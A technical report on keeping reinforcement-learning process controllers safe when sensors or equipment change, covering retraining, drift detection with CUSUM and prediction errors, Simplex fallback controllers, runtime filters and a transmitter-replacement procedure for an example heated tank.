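*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned controller on a simulated reactor with a fluctuating feed temperature. A neural network calculates the best valve opening from two temperatures, and a PI controller (PID without the derivative term) removes the difference between that value and the actual opening. This combination had an average economic score of −0.84, where higher is better. A network fitted to steady-state data scored −0.90, and a conventional optimizer scored −3.23. The optimizer was a weak baseline because it used a single setpoint, calculated for one feed temperature, for the whole run.

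The PI loop also offers less protection here than one might expect, because it moves the valve to the position that the network calculates, so any error in the network still reaches the valve. ABB's reactor divides the work more clearly, with the policy choosing a temperature setpoint and a separate PID loop adjusting the cooling to hold it.

### Retraining at intervals

With periodic retraining, engineers collect recent data, update the simulator or prediction model, train a new policy, test it, and replace the old one. The policy doesn't change between updates. Periodic retraining therefore assumes that the plant changes slowly compared with the retraining cycle, or that engineers can use a fallback controller until the new version is ready.

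The cooling plants with daily retraining provide the best field evidence, although their energy savings can't be credited to the retraining alone.

Zhuo and colleagues tested retraining in simulation by reducing their reactor's volume from 7.08 to 6.90 cubic metres, about 2.5 percent. Fine-tuning the existing policy worked better than training a new one. But a new policy is a weak baseline, because engineers would first want to know whether fine-tuning beats leaving the existing policy alone. The reward also includes the reactant's concentration, which they say is difficult to measure in real time, so a real plant would need some way to obtain it.

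Old data can delay the correction. Suppose engineers retrain the tank's controller every week on the last 30 days of data, and the heater became 30 percent stronger a week ago. If each day's data is equally informative, fitting a single model to all 30 days gives a b of about 0.107 instead of 0.13. If engineers know when the change happened, they can leave out the earlier data, but they may then need to run a short test to make the remaining data informative.

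### The dispute over continuous learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed RL systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies when the environment is too complex for the agent to have found the best policy in training, and a reliable reward is still available in service. If engineers freeze the policy, they discard information about how to improve it. Meanwhile, equipment ages, owners change their goals, new situations arise, and the agent's own actions alter its environment. Behdin and colleagues think domain randomization can help at the start but can't cover everything that happens over a long deployment.

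They also dispute that a frozen policy is safer. The system around a fixed policy still changes. Tests of u = −8y with the original heater are a poor guide to how the same policy behaves with a heater 2.5 times as strong, where the loop is unstable. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy will either degrade or depend on people to intervene, and that both carry risks.

Their main evidence comes from software businesses. Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a model and collect data for the next update. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft credited online reinforcement learning with over $30 million in extra annual revenue. In a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a frozen policy failed as friction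 built up, while one that continued learning kept working.

The Cursor figures don't separate the benefit of continual updates from that of RL in general. Both businesses also have far more data than most plants. At one reading a minute, the example tank would take about 760 years to collect as many readings as Cursor Tab receives requests in a day. A bad suggestion also does either business little harm.

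Engineers freeze policies because they worry about what further updates might do. Saxena and Scheinker, for example, freeze theirs to prevent policy drift, meaning unintended changes in the policy as it operates. Even with only one adjustable gain, the adaptive controller for the tank with the faulty thermometer drifted into instability.

Exploratory actions could push real equipment into unsafe conditions, which is why Yonezawa and colleagues train in simulation. Probing also worsens performance while it continues, as the example tank showed.

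Continuous learning also leaves assessors without a fixed controller to validate, and engineers without one whose behaviour they can reproduce after an incident. Behdin and colleagues recommend continual validation, monitoring and fallback policies. Lyft's developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", even though Lyft validated its system by alternating between policies in service. Operators of a critical plant have less freedom to run such experiments.

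The case for continuous learning is weakest when sensors change. Behdin and colleagues accept that a degraded sensor can corrupt the reward, and they restrict their argument to rewards that engineers can trust. If the tank's reward depends only on a thermometer that reads two degrees high, a policy that learned to eliminate the displayed error would earn a perfect reward while leaving the tank two degrees too cold, slightly worse than the frozen policy.

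Behdin and colleagues argue convincingly that a controller needs some way to adapt over a long deployment, but their evidence doesn't show that a neural network in a critical plant should update itself without review. An adaptive loop with a few bounded parameters, or retraining with tests before each release, can handle many of the same changes and lets engineers check more of the system. Neither side offers a controlled trial that compares continuous learning with regular retraining on an industrial plant.

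### Matching the method to the change

The table applies these options to the example tank. Its recommendations are engineering judgments, because no study has compared all six methods on one plant. "Excitation" here means how much the setpoint and heater power vary in normal operation or in a planned test.

| Kind of change | Speed | Available excitation | Cost of a bad action | Recommended option |
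|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer develops an offset | Sudden or gradual | Any amount | Any | Recalibrate it against an independent thermometer |
| Technician re-ranges the transmitter | Sudden, known date | None needed | High | Correct the scaling and keep the frozen policy |
| Heater strength varies within a known range | Minutes to hours | Low | High | Frozen policy trained over that range |
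| Heater strength varies within a known range | Minutes to hours | High | Moderate | Policy with memory |
| Heater suddenly loses strength | Sudden, unannounced | Moderate | High | Adaptive loop beneath the policy, with bounded parameters |
| Heater wears out gradually | Months | Low, apart from scheduled tests | High | RL chooses PID gains from an approved range after each test |
| Contractor installs a much stronger heater | Sudden, known date | High during commissioning | High | Fallback controller, then retraining on new data |
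| Best setpoint varies with the product | Hours to days | Moderate | Low within set limits | RL supplies the setpoint to a PID loop |
| Best setpoint keeps shifting unpredictably, with frequent and trusted quality measurements | Continuous | High | Low within set limits | Continuous learning of the setpoint |

Changes that happen together can alter the choice between adapting and keeping a frozen gain. With a heater 30 percent stronger and readings a minute late, the original gain of 8 is unstable. An adaptive loop that estimated the heater correctly but was designed for prompt readings would aim for a gain of 6.15. This gives a modulus of 0.89, so the temperature would still swing for a long time. The frozen compromise gain of 5.1 gives 0.81 and settles faster, although its training never included a delay.

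## Detecting that a sensor or the plant has changed

Those recommendations depend on engineers knowing what has changed. Work orders document some changes, but a thermometer can drift or a heat exchanger can foul for months before anyone notices.

Engineers can detect a change by monitoring the reward or cost that the policy learned from. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work on traffic control in which Salkham and Cahill monitored a moving average of rewards. In a plant, such an alarm can come very late. If the example tank's heater becomes 30 percent stronger while small random disturbances keep moving the temperature, the frozen policy's average penalty rises by only 1 percent. Engineers would need about eight weeks of one-minute readings to distinguish that rise from chance (at two standard errors).

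Cost is also an ambiguous sign of a fault. It rises in a draughty week even when all the equipment is working properly. When sensors are faulty, it may barely change, as in Saad Saoud's simulated building, or fall, as energy cost did in the simulations by Xu and colleagues.

### Four signals to monitor

Engineers can compare the policy's inputs with its training data. The simplest checks use each input's average, spread and range. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how inputs normally vary together. For example, if two thermometers always agreed in training, a two-degree gap between them is very unusual, even if each reading is within its usual range. These checks need no plant model, but a new product or a hot summer can also trigger them.

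A second signal is the one-step prediction error, which a self-tuning regulator also uses. Here the model stays fixed:

ε = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − 0.1u(k)

With the 30 percent stronger heater, the error ε contains an extra 0.03u, where u is the command. Software that fits a straight line relating the error to the command can detect this slope at two standard errors after a little over an hour. Reaching the same threshold using the cost took eight weeks.

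Redundancy provides a third signal. Two thermometers in the same liquid should agree. Without a second sensor, engineers can often use a mass or energy balance. For example, the flow into a vessel minus the flow out should match the rate at which its level rises.

Control-performance indices use only the loop's ordinary operating data. The best known is the Harris index, the ratio of the lowest variance any feedback controller could achieve, given the loop's dead time, to the actual variance. The best possible score is 1, and the tank's trained policy scores 0.99.

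The table shows how these signals respond to several changes in the tank under the frozen policy, with the same random disturbances throughout.

| Change | Spread of readings | Prediction error | Difference from a healthy second thermometer | Harris index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 2 degrees high | Unchanged, but the average moves by 0.22 degrees | 2 degrees for one minute, then 0.2 | 2 degrees | 0.99 |
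| Sensor doubles every deviation | 2.8 times as large | Grows with the command | Grows with the deviation | 0.51 |
| Heater doubles in strength | 1.4 times as large | Grows with the command | None | 0.51 |
| Heater 30 percent stronger | Almost unchanged | Grows with the command | None | 0.98 |
| Readings arrive a minute late | 1.9 times as large | Grows with each change in the command | Varies as the temperature moves | 0.27 |

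The Harris index is good at finding loops that oscillate or respond slowly, but it can't detect an offset, because an offset doesn't change the variance. It also gives the same score whether the sensor's gain or the heater's gain has doubled.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a frozen policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Its main measure is the probability that a detector gives a higher abnormality score after a fault than at the same moment in a fault-free run, so guessing scores 50 percent. Statistics of recent readings scored above 99 percent for noisy, missing and scrambled readings. Prediction error was the best detector of altered dynamics, scoring 93 percent for a sudden change and 87 percent for a gradual one. No detector scored above 70 percent for late readings.

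A detector with a high score could still be slow to raise an alarm. After the sudden change in dynamics, the prediction-error detector took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise one. Its threshold was the largest error in a set of normal data, and few errors exceeded that threshold even after the change. The detector based on recent readings scored slightly lower, at 90 percent, but took only 27 steps.

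The sudden change was also large, making each movement 2.2 times its normal size. When movements were only 15 percent larger than normal, the prediction-error detector scored 61 percent. Mittag and colleagues also added the sensor faults to existing recordings, so the policy never reacted to them. In a working plant, the policy would react, and its commands would change the readings the detector receives.

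### The CUSUM test

A small, lasting change may never produce a reading extreme enough to trigger an alarm. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect such a change by adding up deviations from the expected value over successive readings. It works well on the difference between two redundant thermometers, because the true temperature cancels out.

Let d(k) be that difference at minute k. From a period when both thermometers are known to be accurate, engineers calculate its average m and standard deviation σ. The software then computes

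z(k) = [d(k) − m] / σ

S⁺(k) = max[0, S⁺(k−1) + z(k) − A]

S⁻(k) = max[0, S⁻(k−1) − z(k) − A]

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm sounds when either exceeds a threshold H. S⁺ detects upward shifts and S⁻ detects downward ones. The allowance A pulls both sums back towards zero when nothing has changed. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the best allowance as half the shift that engineers want to detect, so A is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

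Suppose m is 0, σ is 0.2 degrees and H is 5, and the first thermometer starts reading 0.2 degrees high. The test might then run as follows.

| Minute after the shift | Difference (degrees) | z | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
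| 9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

S⁻ stays at zero, and S⁺ triggers the alarm in the tenth minute. No single difference reaches three standard deviations, a common limit on ordinary control charts. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart with that limit takes 44 samples on average to detect a shift this small, while the CUSUM takes 10. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often run both.

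The sums also help estimate when the change began and how large it is. The change probably began just after S⁺ was last zero, as it did here. The estimated size of the shift is σA + σS⁺/N, where N is the number of samples since then. Here that is 0.1 + 0.2 × 5.7/10, or 0.21 degrees.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. For a threshold of 5, tables from the statistics-software company SAS give an average of 465 samples between false alarms and 10.4 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. For higher thresholds, engineers can use an approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas reproduces. The average number of samples before one of the two sums raises an alarm is

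[exp(2A(H + 1.166)) − 2A(H + 1.166) − 1] / (2A²)

Running both sums halves the time between false alarms. To calculate the detection time, engineers replace A with A minus the shift, here −0.5. The table gives the results as times, assuming one sample a minute.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 465 samples, or 7.8 hours | 10 minutes |
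| 8 | About 9,600 samples, or 6.6 days | 16 minutes |
| 12 | About 520,000 samples, or a year | 24 minutes |

A false alarm every 7.8 hours is about one per shift, and operators would soon ignore the alarms. Even a threshold of 8 is too low for a large site, because a hundred pairs of thermometers would produce a false alarm about every hour and a half. Raising the threshold to 12 would make false alarms rarer and delay detection by only another eight minutes. However, these figures assume that the noise is normally distributed and that each sample is independent of the last, and real plant data often meet neither condition.

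*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) explains that successive readings resemble each other when they are taken faster than disturbances die away. One-minute readings of a slow process are a typical case. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM designed for a false alarm every 200 samples produces one every 38 when successive samples have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between two thermometers' readings is less affected by this correlation, but if one thermometer responds more slowly than the other, some of the temperature change remains in the difference.

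The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each value from earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This can hide a change, because the model starts predicting the shifted values and the error shrinks, which Chin and Apley (2008) describe as "forecast recovery" in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*. In the tank, a two-degree sensor jump causes a prediction error of two degrees for one minute and only 0.2 degrees afterwards. With a correlation of 0.9, the charts that Chin and Apley tested typically needed about 130 samples to detect a step 1.5 times the size of the noise, compared with about 5 for independent data.

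Engineers can also sample less often. If the correlation is 0.5 after one minute and halves with each further minute, it is 0.03 after five minutes. With one sample every five minutes, a threshold of 8 gives a false alarm about once a month and detects the shift in about 80 minutes.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several tests to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm only when three tests all detect a change, which slows detection. This rule can also miss some faults completely. If the readings of two sensors stop moving together but each keeps its usual distribution, only the test that examines them jointly can detect the change, so the system raises no alarm.

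### Telling a sensor change from a plant change

An alarm may show that something has changed without showing what. Let c again be how far the reading moves when the true temperature moves by one degree, and b the effect of one unit of heater command. Since y = cx, the tank's readings obey

y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + cb u(k)

Engineers can estimate the 0.9 and the product cb from the commands and readings, but not c or b separately. A sensor that doubles every deviation (c = 2, b = 0.1) fits the data just as well as a heater that has doubled in strength (c = 1, b = 0.2), and more data or a larger neural network doesn't help tell them apart. An adaptive or learning controller can therefore restore smooth control in both cases, but with the faulty sensor it will hold the true temperature at the wrong value after a setpoint change.

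Offsets have the same problem. Suppose either the thermometer starts reading two degrees high or the room becomes two degrees warmer. In both cases, the frozen policy settles with a reading 0.22 degrees above the setpoint and a command 1.78 units below its usual value. But the tank is 1.78 degrees too cold in the first case and 0.22 degrees too warm in the second.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) argues that when a plant and its policy are deterministic, new states or actions under an unchanged policy probably mean the dynamics have changed. This holds only if the recorded states are accurate, because re-ranging a transmitter also produces new recorded states.

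The data may help show whether the sensor or the plant has changed. A sensor that doubles every deviation also makes random disturbances look twice as large, although the disturbances may really have grown. A sudden sensor offset causes the one-minute spike in prediction error, but a slow drift does not. A warmer room produces a steady error of 0.2 from the start.

To settle the question, engineers need information that doesn't come through the suspect sensor:

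- A second thermometer shows whether the two readings still agree. If they don't, a third can show which one is wrong, unless two share the same fault.
- A laboratory sample or a reading from a portable reference instrument gives the true value at one operating point. Engineers need values at two different temperatures to separate an offset from a gain error.
- In a calibration check, a technician exposes the sensor to known temperatures, which tests it without involving the plant.
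- A physical balance compares the reading with other measured quantities. In the tank, a room thermometer would show whether the room had become warmer.

Independent measurements are often slow. If the laboratory tests one sample a day, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

A software prediction is a weaker substitute for a second instrument. Xu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict a building's temperature from past readings and commands, and another to choose between that prediction and the sensor's latest reading. This method can reject isolated false readings, but the prediction depends on the same sensor's history, so a lasting offset will probably affect it too.

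Sensor errors can last a long time, as one did at Byron, a nuclear power station in Illinois. Its operators calculated each reactor's heat output partly from the feedwater flow, and used ultrasonic meters to correct the older flow measurements. If the corrected flow is too low, so is the calculated power, and a reactor can exceed its licensed limit while the operators' screens show it within the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that this had happened for periods from May 2000.

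A balance check revealed the error. According to an NRC event report, the meters' supplier notified Byron of discrepancies in August 2003, after a test compared the flow in the main feedwater pipe with the flows measured in the four individual lines. One reactor had potentially run about 0.6 percent, or 22 megawatts of heat, above its limit. The NRC rated the safety significance as very low, but its *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* links this type of meter to excess power at six nuclear plants. Byron's check worked because the meters disagreed, and it would have missed the error if they had all read low by the same fraction, since the flows would still have added up.

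### Why good feedback hides drift

A good controller keeps the sensor reading at the setpoint, so a gradual change often shows up in the controller's commands rather than in the reading. Saad Saoud cites work by Chahine and Noura on heating and ventilation systems whose control loops mask the signs of a sensor fault or move them elsewhere.

Suppose the example tank's controller has integral action and the tank needs 40 units of heat to stay 40 degrees above its surroundings. As the heater wears to half strength, the command rises from 40 to 80 units while the average temperature stays at the setpoint. If the heater's maximum command is 100 units, the temperature trend gives little warning until the heater has lost 60 percent of its strength, after which the tank can't stay warm enough. An alarm on the command would give warning much earlier.

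Sensor drift is harder to detect this way. If the thermometer drifts until it reads two degrees high, the command falls only from 40 to 38 units, and a slightly warmer room would cause the same drop.

Small deliberate test signals can reveal changes that go unnoticed in routine operation because there is too little excitation. Suppose engineers add random extra commands with a standard deviation of one unit for 100 minutes, while disturbances move the tank's temperature by about 0.1 degrees each minute. They can then estimate cb with a standard error of 0.01, so a 30 percent stronger heater would shift the estimate by about three standard errors. During the test, the standard deviation of the temperature rises from 0.10 to 0.14 degrees.

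That may be acceptable once a month but not during a delicate production run. A heater test also can't separate c from b, however large the signal. Engineers can instead measure c directly by raising the setpoint a few degrees and checking both temperatures with a reference thermometer.

### From an alarm to an updated policy

*Dual regularized policy updating and shiftpoint detection for automated deployment* (Vantilborgh, Staessens and colleagues, 2024) combines shift detection with automatic, regularized policy updates for RL controllers on industrial mechatronic systems. Regularization generally means penalizing large or complicated changes, which should make each update easier to check.

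Estimating when the change happened helps with retraining. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work that uses recorded data to test whether the best policy's Q-function has changed, then uses the estimated change point to select data for further learning. In the example of the heater that became stronger a week ago, this would exclude the three weeks of data from before the change.

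*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tested detection and updating together on a simulated walking robot that keeps learning. A one-sided CUSUM, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 8, monitors the prediction error of the robot's learned model. After an alarm, the software discards most of the old data but keeps training the existing policy and model.

When Yang doubled gravity in three simulation runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in each run, with no earlier false alarms. But it checked the error only once every 100 frames, so the three runs together included only about 1,000 checks before the change. Siegmund's formula predicts a false alarm about every 19,000 checks even with ideal data, so this test is far too short to estimate the false-alarm rate.

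Discarding old data helped after a large change but not after a smaller one. From 30,000 to 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, the robot averaged a score of 459 when it discarded its old data and 256 when it kept all of it. For this comparison, Yang triggered the update at the known moment of change. When gravity increased by half, the robot that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it reached about 716.

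Yang's detector compares each error with the average of about 100 recent values, so that the robot's gradual learning doesn't trigger alarms. On a plant, this moving baseline would also hide gradual wear. With the CUSUM example's two thermometers read once a minute, the sum would not grow steadily if the drift were slower than about 2.6 degrees a day. A frozen policy doesn't need a moving baseline, so engineers can fix the baseline at the last calibration.

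Automatic updating is riskier when the sensor has changed. Yang's method assumes that the shift changes how the robot's state evolves, not how observations represent that state. If software retrains the tank's model on readings from a transmitter that doubles every deviation, the prediction error returns to normal and the alarm stops, but the transmitter is still wrong. Engineers should check the transmitter against an independent reference before allowing the update.

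## Carrying out a sensor or machinery change and returning the controller to service

A planned change is easier to handle than drift, because engineers know what will change and when. Suppose the example tank's temperature transmitter is due to be replaced with a model that responds in 5 seconds instead of 20 and has an internal filter to smooth its signal.

The controller acts once a minute, so the faster response makes little difference. The transmitter's filter matters more, because its factory setting is a time constant of 60 seconds. Inst Tools explains that a transmitter's output covers 63 percent of a sudden change in one time constant. Until someone changes that setting, the new transmitter will respond more slowly in service than the one it replaces.

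The steps below draw on safety rules, research on fallback controllers and accounts of real deployments. The order of the steps and most of the numerical criteria are this report's own, chosen for this tank, and a different plant would need its own numbers. The tank runs 40 degrees above its surroundings, so the command u can range from −40 (heater off) to 60. The product spoils if the tank gets more than 5 degrees too warm.

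### Protections that should already be in place

The simplest protection is to limit the size of the policy's commands. Holding one extra unit of heat indefinitely warms the tank by one degree, so with a limit of 20 units either way, a faulty policy can move the temperature by at most 20 degrees. A limit of 5 units reduces that to 5 degrees.

Engineers can also limit how fast the command changes, which protects equipment and gives operators time to react. But this can make control worse. If the command can change by only 4 units a minute, a tank that starts 5 degrees too warm becomes almost 0.9 degrees too cold before it settles, because the policy can't restore the heat quickly enough. (The calculations below use only the size limit.)

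The controller that Luo and colleagues ran on cooling plants had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the rule-based controller took over. Lademann and colleagues enforced a minimum running time of three hours for the heat and power units in Darmstadt by removing forbidden choices from the policy's options.

A fallback controller needs a rule for when to take over. The best-known approach is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade control software on a running plant. They describe a factory that rejected a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change its control code had stopped production. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*,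 Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated Simplex on a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films.

Simplex pairs a complex controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision module lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still bring the plant back to safety. Checking that the plant is within limits now isn't enough, because it may already be too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time.

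Suppose the tank's fallback is u = −4y, which halves any deviation each minute, and disturbances add at most half a degree a minute. From 5 degrees too warm, the fallback brings the tank to 3 degrees or less in one minute. The decision module must therefore make sure that the policy can't push the tank past 5 degrees before the next check. With commands limited to 20 units, this requires

0.9x + 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 ≤ 5

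so the fallback has to take over at 2.8 degrees. With a limit of 10 units, it can wait until 3.9 degrees. Tighter limits on the policy's commands therefore let it stay in control over a wider range of temperatures.

On more complicated plants, the region from which the fallback can recover is hard to calculate, and a cautious estimate causes unnecessary switches to the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by calculating regions for several fallback controllers in advance. On a mobile robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

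Engineers also have to decide how the policy regains control after a fallback. In Darmstadt it regained control automatically, while in the cooling plants an operator had to flip a switch. The manual method is better after a sensor change, because the fault that triggered the fallback may still be there when the temperature recovers.

### A runtime filter on the tank

A runtime filter checks every command and changes an unsafe one as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. These filters allow only commands that keep h from falling too quickly.

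For the tank, h = 5 − x, which is the margin left before the product spoils. Suppose the filter lets at most half of this margin disappear in a minute, even with the worst disturbance:

5 − (0.9x + 0.1u + 0.5) ≥ 0.5(5 − x)

This simplifies to

u ≤ 20 − 4x

If the tank is 4 degrees too warm and a faulty policy commands 15 units of extra heat, the filter reduces the command to 4. The tank then gets at most 4.5 degrees too warm, compared with 5.6 without the filter. The healthy policy, u = −8x, meets the condition unless the tank is more than 5 degrees too cold, so the filter rarely changes its commands.

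Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of these filters. Near the edge of the safe region, a filter can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuator. There may also be no command that satisfies both the barrier and the actuator's limits. For example, if disturbances could add 5 degrees a minute, a tank already 4 degrees too warm would need a command of −41, but turning the heater off gives only −40.

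### When the protections share the policy's fault

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify a runtime filter again when they change the main controller. This makes it easier to retrain a policy, but the exemption doesn't apply when they replace the temperature transmitter, because the filter also uses its reading.

Suppose the new transmitter reads 3 degrees low and the policy is commanding too much heat. The filter uses the false reading, so it lets the tank settle as much as 7.4 degrees too warm while the screen shows an error of only 4.4 degrees. Switching to the fallback doesn't solve the problem, because with this transmitter the fallback holds the tank 2.4 degrees too warm, compared with 2.7 degrees for a healthy policy. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once.

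An outdated model causes a similar failure. If contractors install a heater 2.5 times as strong and nobody updates the filter's model, the filter still allows a command of 20 when the tank is at its setpoint. One minute later the tank could be 5.5 degrees too warm.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses changes in the plant by adding a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model. If the estimate gets too large, a robust fallback controller takes over. But the guarantees assume that no sensor or actuator fails, so they don't cover a faulty transmitter.

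A second transmitter helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that different sensing methods reduce this risk. The filter could use another type of thermometer, for example. The safety instrumented system has its own sensor and cuts power to this tank's heater at 8 degrees above the setpoint, regardless of the control system's reading.

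According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller should act only while the assumptions behind its safety still hold. Replacing the transmitter puts one of those assumptions in doubt, so in the procedure below, the policy keeps using the old transmitter until engineers have tested the new one. The filter and the fallback stay on the old one even longer.

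### Step 1: Screen the change

Management of change is the formal review that a plant carries out before altering equipment, software or procedures. In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119 requires it for processes that hold large enough quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. Suppose the tank belongs to one. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the rule, the employer's procedures must address these points before any change:

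- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Suppose the tank's specification requires a range of 0 to 200 °C, an accuracy of 1 degree and a response time of 30 seconds or less. The new transmitter meets all three requirements, so a technician could reasonably fit it without a review. But the specification doesn't cover the internal filter, and two transmitters that both meet it can differ by 0.6 degrees, which changes the policy's command by 4.8 units.

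This kind of mistake can be dangerous even with ordinary equipment. *When Is a RIK Not a RIK?* (2009) describes a control valve that staff replaced in kind. The new valve had a built-in transducer, so the installers added ten feet of wire, with a splice. Rainwater entered the conduit, and the plant had a significant loss of containment.

The insurer's guide *Replacement in Kind* (AXA XL Risk Consulting, 2020) warns that staff may have adjusted a process to suit a worn part. It also counts turning advanced process control on or off as a change. By that standard, switching the learned controller off for the work and back on afterwards would need a review.

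Plants can reduce this risk by adding signal properties to the specification of every instrument that feeds a policy. These should include damping, scaling, resolution, update interval and the value the instrument sends when it fails. For the tank, engineers could treat the new transmitter as a replacement in kind only if its reading stays within 0.1 degrees of the old one and has the same damping. It meets neither condition, so it goes to review.

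### Step 2: List everything that uses the signal

The temperature signal is the only input to the tank's policy, but it also goes to the fallback, the runtime filter, the alarms and the drift detector. If the policy normalizes its input, the list should also include the stored average and spread. It should also include any rate of change or running average that software calculates from the signal.

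On a larger plant this takes longer. Luo and colleagues chose 50 of 176 available measurements as inputs to their model, which also predicted 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. While checking their data, they found that some sensors used different units from the constraints. In another example, from Control Global, a replacement flow transmitter needs a square-root conversion and a meter factor.

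Engineers can check where the transmitter's signal is used by adding one degree to it in an offline copy of the control system and recording everything that changes. This is better than searching the software for the transmitter's name, which will find most uses but may miss a copied or renamed signal. When the degree is added, the policy's command should fall by 8 units, the fallback's by 4, and the filter's upper limit by 4. This step is complete when every value that changes is on the list and has someone responsible for checking it.

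A common mistake is to update the policy's scaling but forget the filter's. Normal operation may not reveal the error, because the filter rarely intervenes.

### Step 3: Run both transmitters and fit a correction

The technician installs the new transmitter in the same liquid as the old one, as close to it as possible. Luo and colleagues note that even perfectly calibrated sensors can disagree if they measure at slightly different points. The policy keeps using the old transmitter while software records both.

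Operators then change the setpoint by a few degrees. The new reading lags behind the old one and closes 63 percent of the gap in the first minute, which reveals the 60-second filter. Software could correct for this lag by calculating

x(k) = [y(k) − 0.37y(k−1)] / 0.63

but that would amplify any noise added after the filter by a factor of 1.7. It is better to reduce the transmitter's damping to 5 seconds and repeat the test.

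The remaining difference is an offset of 0.6 degrees, with the new transmitter reading higher. Fitting a line to data from steady production can give the wrong correction. Suppose the temperature varies by only 0.1 degrees (one standard deviation) and the new transmitter's noise is 0.05 degrees. Noise then makes up a fifth of the variance in its readings, so a standard linear fit that predicts the old reading from the new one has a slope of about 0.8, even though the true slope is 1. A 2-degree deviation would then reach the policy as 1.6 degrees.

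Operators can avoid this problem by holding the tank for half an hour at each of three temperatures: 3 degrees below the setpoint, the setpoint, and 3 degrees above it. If the old transmitter has the same noise, these 90 readings give the slope to within about 0.01. The correction is acceptable if the slope is between 0.98 and 1.02 and the corrected reading is, on average, within 0.1 degrees of the old one at each temperature. Recording should continue through at least one full production cycle, because some faults appear only when the plant is hot or starting up.

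Engineers also need to know which transmitter is right. If a reference thermometer agrees with the new one, the old transmitter has been reading 0.6 degrees low. The policy has therefore been holding the tank about half a degree too warm, and operators may have adjusted the rest of the process to that temperature.

Engineers subtract 0.6 from the new reading before passing it to the policy, so that replacing the transmitter doesn't also change the tank's temperature. They can correct the temperature later as a separate change. The filter needs the true temperature, so they add 0.6 to the old transmitter's reading while the filter still uses it.

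### Step 4: Replay records and simulate the loop

Engineers now feed the recorded readings from both transmitters to two copies of the frozen policy. The commands differ by 4.8 units on average without the correction. With the correction, the average difference should be below 0.8 units, and 95 percent of individual differences should be below 2 units. If noise were the only cause, 95 percent of the differences would be within about 1.1 units.

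Testing relationships that engineers already understand also helps. Luo and colleagues built a few dozen such tests for their model. One checked how the predicted energy use changed with the number of running chillers, because an earlier model had predicted well without taking its own actions into account. The combined score from these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. For the tank, a similar test would check that a one-degree rise in the corrected reading lowers the command by 7 to 9 units.

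Replay doesn't test the closed loop, so engineers also simulate it. They should vary the heater's strength from half to 1.3 times its original value and include likely mistakes, such as leaving the damping at 60 seconds. A reasonable criterion is that a 2-degree upset shrinks to 0.2 degrees within five minutes, with less than 0.5 degrees of overshoot.

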